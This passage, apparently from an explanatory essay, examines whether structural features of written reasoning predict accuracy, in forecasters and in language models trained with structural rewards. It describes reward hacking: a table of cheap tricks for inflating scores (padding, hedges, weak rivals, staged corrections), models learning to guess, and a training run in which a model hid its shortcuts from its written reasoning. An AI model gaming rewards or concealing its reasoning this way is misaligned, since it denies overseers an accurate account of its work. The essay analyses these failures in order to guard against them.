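The correlations are modest, and the largest, 0.32, corresponds to about 10% of the variation in accuracy. But complexity and comparison classes predicted accuracy in both tournaments, while tentative words did so only in 2019. Training in the earlier tournament made forecasters more accurate and their rationales less tentative, which is another reason not to reward hedges simply for being there.

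Length explains some of the pattern. In 2019, it correlated with accuracy at 0.12 and with each measure of complexity at more than 0.70. By a rough calculation, holding length constant leaves a correlation with accuracy of about 0.16 for dialectical complexity and close to zero for elaborative complexity. Weighing conflicting views may therefore help predict accuracy beyond the effect of length, but giving more reasons for one view seems to add little.

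The higher correlations in the earlier tournament need more caution. Some of its forecasters had training, worked in teams or belonged to groups of "superforecasters", whom the organizers had selected for past accuracy. The training recommended comparison classes, so trained forecasters could have used the phrases they had learned but been more accurate for other reasons. The 2019 forecasters were not in such groups, so their lower correlations are probably a better guide.

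This design has two advantages over most classroom studies. First, nobody knew the outcomes when the forecasters wrote, and the programs that scored complexity didn't use them, so the answers couldn't leak into the writing or the scores. Second, each forecaster answered many questions (about 57 on average in 2019), so luck on any one question mattered less.

Two rationales about North Korea show why that matters. One forecaster saw no sign of a slowdown and expected another test. AutoIC, the program that scored complexity, gave this rationale a 1.5. Another forecaster described a cycle of threats and negotiations, considered what might push North Korea either way, and judged a launch possible but not very likely. This rationale scored 4. North Korea launched only short-range missiles before the September 30 deadline, so the complex forecast was better. But North Korea tested a medium-range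 missile on October 2, and the simple forecast would have been better if that test had come three days earlier.

The study compares forecasters rather than individual rationales. Forecasters who write more complex rationales tend to be somewhat more accurate, but this doesn't show that a person forecasts more accurately when their rationales are more complex, or that making a rationale more complex would improve the forecast.

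### Scoring complexity by computer

AutoIC scores text using a list of more than 3,500 words and phrases. A text starts with a score of 1, and "on the other hand" adds 2 points. Words that suggest differentiation can raise the score to at most 3. A higher score requires words that suggest integration, such as "integrated with".

AutoIC agrees more closely with trained coders when it scores more text, because errors in individual paragraphs partly cancel out. The correlation averages about 0.46 for single paragraphs and about 0.82 for whole documents. AutoIC is therefore better suited to comparing forecasters over dozens of rationales than to grading one student's paragraph.

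Word lists also conflict with the idea behind the scale. According to the scoring manual, phrases like "on the other hand" may alert human coders to differentiation but are neither necessary nor sufficient for a score. Robertson, Aiello and Quercia (2019), in *The Language of Dialogue Is Complex*, object that AutoIC measures what people say rather than how they say it. They trained a program that also uses grammar, such as the proportions of nouns and verbs.

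On the official test for coders, which has 30 paragraphs, Robertson and colleagues report an F1 score almost 25% higher than earlier programs achieved. But their best-known combination of vocabulary and grammar had an average squared error of 1.80, compared with 1.33 for AutoIC. It was right more often, but its errors were larger. Thirty paragraphs are also too few to establish which program is better.

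### Raising a complexity score

A student could easily exploit AutoIC. Starting the sentence about tilt with "On the other hand" would raise the score by up to 2 points without changing the argument. A human coder should notice that the student still dismisses the tilt, but people can also learn what human coders want. UBC's *Welcome to the Complexity Materials Download Page* offers the scoring manual and practice paragraphs with the correct scores.

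Writers also produce more complex text when they have time to plan and when they expect someone to judge it. In several experiments, students' complexity scores rose when they expected to discuss their views with a stranger or an expert whose opinion they didn't know. But higher scores didn't always come with better thinking. Suedfeld and colleagues note that this kind of accountability also made people procrastinate, pass decisions to others and give more attention to irrelevant information.

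The closest thing to a test of coaching comes from the last year of the earlier forecasting tournament. According to Karvetski and colleagues, some forecasters expected to be judged on how well their rationales followed the training guidelines, which recommend comparison classes and attention to other perspectives. Others expected to be judged on both their rationales and accuracy. The table compares both groups with trained forecasters who had no such standard for their rationales. Accuracy is in standard deviations above the average forecaster.

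| Trained forecasters | Words per rationale | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals, no standard for rationales | 45.9 | 0.01 |
| Individuals judged on rationales | 61.9 | 0.00 |
| Individuals judged on both | 57.5 | 0.09 |
| Teams, no standard for rationales | 53.6 | 0.21 |
| Teams judged on rationales | 73.2 | 0.18 |
| Teams judged on both | 68.4 | 0.22 |

Forecasters judged only on their rationales wrote over a third more but were no more accurate. The differences in accuracy are small enough that they could be due to chance, and a regression on all four years of data found that this kind of accountability helped slightly (by 0.04 standard deviations, compared with 0.09 for training).

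Their complexity scores rose mainly because they wrote more. According to the regressions, accountability for rationales added about 21 words, which would raise integrative complexity by about 0.14 points on the seven-point scale. Among rationales of the same length, accountability added only another 0.03 points.

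## What happens when models are trained on structure

When forecasters expected to be judged on their rationales, they wrote more without becoming more accurate. Training puts a language model under similar pressure over thousands of attempts, and each high-scoring attempt makes similar ones more likely. A structural metric that predicts right answers in ordinary traces may stop predicting them once developers train a model to raise it.

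### Why a useful score can fail as a target

Choosing traces by their score can make the score a less reliable guide to accuracy, even before any training. Suppose a model writes 100 traces for a problem. Ninety-five are ordinary traces that score from 1 to 8, and their accuracy rises with their score, up to 80%. The other five are padded traces that all score 10 but are right 40% of the time. Across all 100 traces, higher scores may still go with higher accuracy, but the top-scoring trace will be a padded one.

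Training goes further because it changes what the model writes. If padding earns the highest reward, padded traces won't stay at 5% for long.

Several of the studies below use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes several traces for one problem, each trace gets a reward, and training makes the traces with above-average rewards more likely. If the reward depends only on the answer and every trace is right, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that problem. With a bonus for structure, the rewards can differ, but only because of structure. The bonus has the same effect when every trace is wrong, so the model may learn to write better-structured wrong answers.

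A survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, finds a similar contrast between choosing solutions and training models. Process reward models, which score each step, are often better at choosing among finished solutions than models that score only the whole solution. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its own attempts, their advantage is less clear and they may be prone to severe reward hacking.

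### Four cheap ways to raise a score

In the invented chest-pain case, one doctor correctly diagnosed a torn aorta in two sentences and scored low on every structural measure. He could have raised his scores without learning anything more about the patient:

| Trick | Added text | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Padding steps | "Let me set out the findings. Let me take them in turn." | 2 more steps |
| Adding hedges | "This seems likely, but I may be wrong." | 3 more uncertainty markers |
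| Listing weak rivals | "It could also be shingles or a pulled muscle." | 2 more hypotheses |
| Staging a correction | "This is reflux. Wait, that's wrong, because reflux doesn't tear." | 1 more backtrack |

Padding helped BABEL's nonsense essays score higher, and long lists earn points under medical rubrics that don't penalize useless entries. Hedges are just as easy to produce, since a prompt alone made Qwen3-4B express doubt in nearly every trace.

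A staged correction may be the hardest trick to detect because it can look exactly like a real one. A judge sees a mistake and its correction, but can't tell whether the mistake was inserted just to be corrected.

A model can also avoid a penalty by leaving things out of its reasoning, just as a writer can lower the failed-step fraction by omitting dead ends. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

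### Good habits with wrong answers

Researchers can also train a model to imitate reasoning traces that have a certain structure. If the structure is what helps, mistakes in the content should do little harm.

*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy et al., 2025) compares two models on Countdown, a game in which players combine numbers to reach a target. Given 25, 30, 3 and 4, for example, a player can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. After the same reinforcement learning, Qwen-2.5-3B solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama-3.2-3B about 30%. Before training, Qwen already tended to check its work and backtrack, while Llama rarely did either.

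Gandhi and colleagues then trained Llama on example traces with these habits before repeating the reinforcement learning. Llama caught up with Qwen, and it did equally well when all the examples ended in wrong answers. Examples filled with placeholder text of the same length left Llama at about 30–35%, so length alone didn't produce the gain.

This is good evidence that habits of reasoning can help a model improve. But Llama learned the habits from examples, and the later training rewarded success at the game, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if a model were rewarded for backtracking itself. When Llama learned all four habits in the study together, the later training strengthened backtracking and checking but weakened setting subgoals and working backward from the target. Countdown also consists largely of trying combinations and rejecting them, so backtracking may matter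 less in other tasks.

A model can keep a reasoning habit after it stops writing the phrases that usually signal it. Later in training, Qwen stopped writing comments such as "too high" and tried one solution after another until it found the right one. A count of checking phrases would have fallen even though the model was still searching.

### What "structure, not content" means

The subtitle of *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) says that "structure, not content, is what matters". Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on about 4,600 traces from another model, then repeated the training with the traces damaged in different ways. These are the average scores on four mathematics benchmarks:

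| Training traces | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 56.7% |
| Correct traces | 66.3% |
| Traces with wrong answers | 63.1% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| All words such as "wait" and "but" removed | 63.0% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All steps deleted, final solution kept | 49.5% |

The subtitle overstates the result. A model trained on traces with every digit randomized could hardly solve anything, so content matters a great deal once enough of it is corrupted. Differences of 3 or 4 points are also hard to interpret. Removing 20% of the keywords lowered the score by 4.0 points, while removing 50% lowered it by only 0.4, which suggests that some of the smaller effects are due to chance.

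The gain from training depended on the logical order of the steps, which most structural metrics don't measure. Shuffling the steps eliminated the gain, even though it leaves the number of hypotheses, hedges and backtracks unchanged. Removing the keywords would bring a keyword count close to zero, but about two-thirds of the gain remained.

After training on examples with two-thirds of the steps deleted, the model used reasoning keywords 45 times as often as the original, but its average accuracy was 53.5%, lower than before training. These results favor metrics that track how steps depend on one another over counts of particular words.

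### Training on meaningless traces

A stronger test is to train a model on traces that have nothing to do with the problem. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, did this with artificial arithmetic word problems whose every step a program can check. They trained small models from scratch, each on a different kind of trace:

| Training traces | Accuracy on problems as long as those in training | Accuracy on the longest new problems |
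|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0% | 58.0% |
| Valid, then 10% shuffled | 99.9% | 60.1% |
| Valid for another problem with the same number of operations | 81.4% | 17.1% |

The traces borrowed from other problems have good form, since each is a valid argument of the right length. But on harder problems, the model trained on them did little better than always answering 0, which would score about 15%, so good form was not enough to preserve accuracy there. Its 81.4% score came mainly from short problems, which it could apparently solve without a relevant trace.

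But invalid traces can help too. The model trained on lightly shuffled traces never wrote one that passed the checks, yet it was as accurate as the model trained on valid traces. The latter model also often got the right answer after a faulty derivation, and on the longest problems, 31.6% of its right answers had invalid traces.

In other experiments, training on meaningless traces worked better than this. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, 2025) reports that models trained on traces unrelated to the problem were about as accurate as those trained on correct ones, and more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of task. Reinforcement learning then raised accuracy without making the traces more valid. *Position* (2025), a paper that argues against treating traces as thinking, describes a question-answering experiment in which training on incorrect steps worked better than training on correct ones.

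Results on unfamiliar problems differ between the experiments, so the effect of training on meaningless traces probably depends on the task. All the experiments show that a model can become more accurate without its written reasoning becoming sounder. Researchers therefore need to compare training on well-structured traces with training on meaningless ones before they attribute a gain in accuracy to the structure.

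### CEDAR-GRPO pays for structure

Some developers reward structure directly. Park, Lee and Bae (2025), in *Reasoning-Aware GRPO using Process Mining*, added signals about the reasoning procedure to the usual rewards for the answer and its format. A fuller test came in August 2026 from Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026), in *CEDAR-GRPO*. Their subject is abductive reasoning, which means inferring the best explanation from incomplete evidence, as a doctor or detective does. Their reward is

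reward = (correctness + evidence coverage + direction) ÷ 3.

Correctness is 1 or 0, according to an answer key. For evidence coverage, a model judge lists the details in the problem and calculates the share that the trace explicitly connects to its explanation. For direction, the judge gives 1 if the trace reasons from the evidence to an explanation, 0 if it assumes an explanation and then checks the evidence, and 0.5 for a mixture. The judge sees the problem and the trace but not the answer key.

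Averaging lets form outweigh correctness. A wrong answer with perfect coverage and direction earns 0.67, while a right answer with neither earns 0.33.

Salimi and colleagues trained four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters and tested them on 11 tasks not used in training, including murder mysteries, medical exam questions and debugging code. On average, the models trained with CEDAR-GRPO were 7.4 points more accurate than the original models and 2.7 points more accurate than models trained on correctness alone. CEDAR-GRPO beat both for every model on every task.

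Such a consistent result is unlikely to be due to chance, but the structural rewards often added little. The largest gain was 30.8 points, from 26.4% to 57.2%, by a DeepSeek model on the murder mysteries. Training on correctness alone took it to 56.4%, so the other rewards contributed 0.8 points.

The gains also don't seem specific to abductive reasoning. On the four control tasks, which didn't require it, the average advantage over correctness-only training was about 3.0 points, slightly more than on the other seven tasks. The models may have learned from the rewards to attend more closely to the details of a question, which would help on many tasks.

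Another possibility is that the extra rewards simply gave GRPO more to learn from, since a correctness reward provides no training signal when all four traces in a group are right or all are wrong. When Salimi and colleagues trained two models, adding either structural reward to correctness raised average accuracy by only 0.2 to 0.5 points, but adding both raised it by 2.2 points on one model and 3.5 on the other. They conclude that the two rewards complement each other. Repeating the training with different random seeds would show how stable that pattern is.

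### Breadth that nobody rewarded

Salimi and colleagues also measured behaviors that earned no reward, using the traces of the DeepSeek model on ten of the tasks. Their measure of breadth counts the moments at which a trace explores different explanations, and most of the other figures are also counts per trace:

| Measure | Original | Correctness only | CEDAR-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence coverage (rewarded) | 33.1% | 39.1% | 52.9% |
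| Direction, from 0 to 1 (rewarded) | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| Hypothesis breadth | 1.22 | 1.16 | 1.53 |
| Rivals ruled out with a reason | 0.79 | 0.97 | 1.29 |
| Backtracking | 0.69 | 0.93 | 1.09 |
| Uncertainty markers | 0.87 | 0.92 | 1.37 |

The paper interprets the rise in unrewarded behaviors as a broad shift toward exploring alternatives, but the results for individual tasks are less clear. Breadth doubled on the medical questions, from 1.4 to 2.8, and nearly doubled on a task about how new information affects a conclusion, from 1.3 to 2.5. On the other eight tasks, average breadth rose only from 1.19 to 1.25.

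Greater breadth also doesn't explain the gains in accuracy. On the murder mysteries, where accuracy rose most, breadth stayed at 1.5. Correctness-only training raised accuracy there by 30 points while breadth fell to 1.2. Because the counts don't adjust for length, longer traces could account for some of the overall increase in breadth.

In an appendix, Salimi and colleagues rate how easily a model could raise each metric through style, verbosity or formatting. They rate backtracking and uncertainty markers as high-risk because a model can invent corrections and add hedges. They consider evidence coverage and direction more resistant, which is partly why they chose them as rewards. These ratings are estimates that the team didn't test by training models on the high-risk metrics. Because a model can easily add hedges, the rise in hedges from 0.87 to 1.37 is weak evidence of better reasoning.

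Direction is also a questionable measure, because it penalizes reasoning from an explanation to the evidence, which is how doctors and scientists often test hypotheses. A doctor who thinks, "If this were a torn aorta, his blood pressure would differ between his arms," and then checks would lose points. Yet the study's measure of ruling out rival explanations gives credit for such predictions when they fail.

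Salimi and colleagues acknowledge that their judging may be circular, because model judges both supplied the structural rewards and measured whether the reasoning had improved. They used different models for the two roles, gpt-oss-120b in training and Gemini 3 Flash in evaluation, which guards against quirks of a single model. But the two judges had similar instructions and could make the same mistakes, so Salimi and colleagues recommend human evaluation as a check. The accuracy results don't have this problem because they come from answer keys and automatic tests.

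### A reward for writing three lines

An even simpler structural reward did surprisingly well in *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad, 2026). A language model, Kimi K2, wrote 50 small reward programs over five rounds, with the results of earlier rounds as feedback. For each program, Ahmadi and colleagues trained a copy of Llama-3.2-3B on school mathematics problems. Every copy also received the same three basic rewards, two for format and one for the right answer.

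The best program counts lines of reasoning. It gives 3 points for three or more, 2 for two and 1 for one, and takes away a point if there is no reasoning. The model trained with it got 64.9% of the test problems right, compared with 43.8% for the model trained with the basic rewards alone.

Some of that gain may have come from better formatting. The main results count an answer as wrong if it isn't in the required place, and one of the other models scored 9.2 points higher when the researchers accepted answers anywhere in the text. They don't report this figure for the model trained on the basic rewards, so its mathematics could have improved by less than 21 points.

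Ahmadi and colleagues checked whether training with the line counter had led the model to pad its answers. The answers averaged 6.13 lines, about twice the number needed for full points. Correct answers averaged 6.47 lines and wrong ones 5.51, and a larger share of the lines in correct answers contained arithmetic (63% against 51%). They concluded that the model was not padding in the simplest way, but that the audit "does not rule out subtler hacks".

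That caution is justified. The audit covers padding with empty lines, which the program doesn't count anyway. A model could also spread one calculation over three lines or begin with "Let me read the problem." If it padded every answer this way, right answers could still be longer than wrong ones. Comparing its traces with those of the model trained only on the basic rewards would be more informative, especially if people marked which lines contributed something.

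Other programs ruined the training. One gave 3 points for reasoning of 100 to 400 characters and took away a point otherwise. The model learned to cut its work short and got 9.4% of the problems right. To discourage copying, another program took away a point if the right answer appeared in the reasoning. That model learned to avoid the correct number while reasoning, then guessed, and got 5.5% right.

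### Paying only for right answers

One defense is to reward structure only when the answer is right. *Reward Density and Process-Reward Hacking in a Code-Repair MDP*, a Stanford course project, reports that a model gamed a process reward in a small code-repair task and describes other researchers using this condition to avoid the problem.

Lian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ThreadWeaver*, combine it with a cap. They trained Qwen3-8B to split its reasoning into threads that run at the same time. A right answer earns 1 point plus a bonus:

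bonus = the smaller of 0.2 and 0.5 × (1 − longest thread ÷ total length).

If the trace has 10,000 tokens and the longest thread has 7,000, the bonus is 0.15. At 6,000, the bonus reaches its cap of 0.2, so splitting the work further doesn't increase it. A wrong answer always earns 0, however well the model divides the work.

GRPO can undo this careful balance, because it usually divides the differences in reward within a group by their standard deviation:

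| Rewards of four traces | Average | Standard deviation | Signal after division | Signal without division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1, 1 (two right, no bonuses) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1, −1, +1, +1 | −0.5, −0.5, +0.5, +0.5 |
| 1, 1, 1.2, 1.2 (all right, two bonuses) | 1.1 | 0.1 | −1, −1, +1, +1 | −0.1, −0.1, +0.1, +0.1 |

After the division, a bonus of 0.2 has as much influence as a right answer. Lian and colleagues found that this made training unstable and led the model to sacrifice correctness for speed, so they removed the division. The final model averaged 71.9% accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 72.2% for an ordinary reasoning model of the same size, and was up to 1.53 times as fast. Their bonus rewards speed, which they wanted for its own sake, so they didn't have to assume that splitting up the work indicates better reasoning.

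A bonus that is too large can make training fail even when only right answers earn it. One of Kimi K2's programs gave 5 points for a right answer with no more than 30 words of reasoning, and fewer points if the reasoning was longer. The model learned to write almost nothing and guess a number, and it got 3.0% of the problems right, even though the basic rewards also gave points for correctness.

The condition also doesn't stop a model that has solved a problem from adding a staged correction to collect the bonus. And it requires an answer key, so it can't protect structural scores on tasks without one, which is where people most want to use them.

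### Criteria, checks and nonsense

Tying the score to evidence makes the simplest tricks less useful. Adding "it could also be shingles" raises the number of hypotheses but explains none of the patient's findings, so it doesn't increase evidence coverage. A model can still invent connections, though. In an example from Salimi and colleagues, a man gazes into a fountain and walks away whistling, and the question is whether he made a wish on a shooting star or with a penny. The model trained on correctness alone chose the star, explaining that the fountain might have reflected it and the sight might have made him happy. That explanation is absurd, but it accounts for both the fountain and the whistling, so it could earn high coverage. A better score would also depend on whether each detail favors the chosen explanation over its rivals.

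Developers can keep some metrics out of the reward and use them as checks, as Salimi and colleagues did with breadth. A check is most useful if gaming the reward would make its score worse. The number of hedges and backtracks would probably rise with padding as well as with better reasoning, so an increase is hard to interpret. The share of false statements or irrelevant sentences would be more informative. A check also loses its value if developers keep choosing the version of the model that scores best on it.

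Nonsense baselines test whether the meaning of a structural reward matters. Researchers could train a second model with the same range of structural scores, assigned at random among the traces for each problem. If that model improved as much as the first, the gain wouldn't depend on rewarding good structure. Ahmadi and colleagues trained a model on five randomly chosen programs, but these included the one that rewarded very short reasoning, and accuracy fell to 2.4%. The result shows how much harm one bad reward can do, but the experiment isn't a neutral baseline.

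The scorer needs a similar test before training begins. Researchers could pair each problem with a well-written trace for a different problem, as Puduppully and colleagues did in training. A judge of evidence coverage should score these traces near zero, while a count of hedges or backtracks would give them the same scores as when paired with their original problems.
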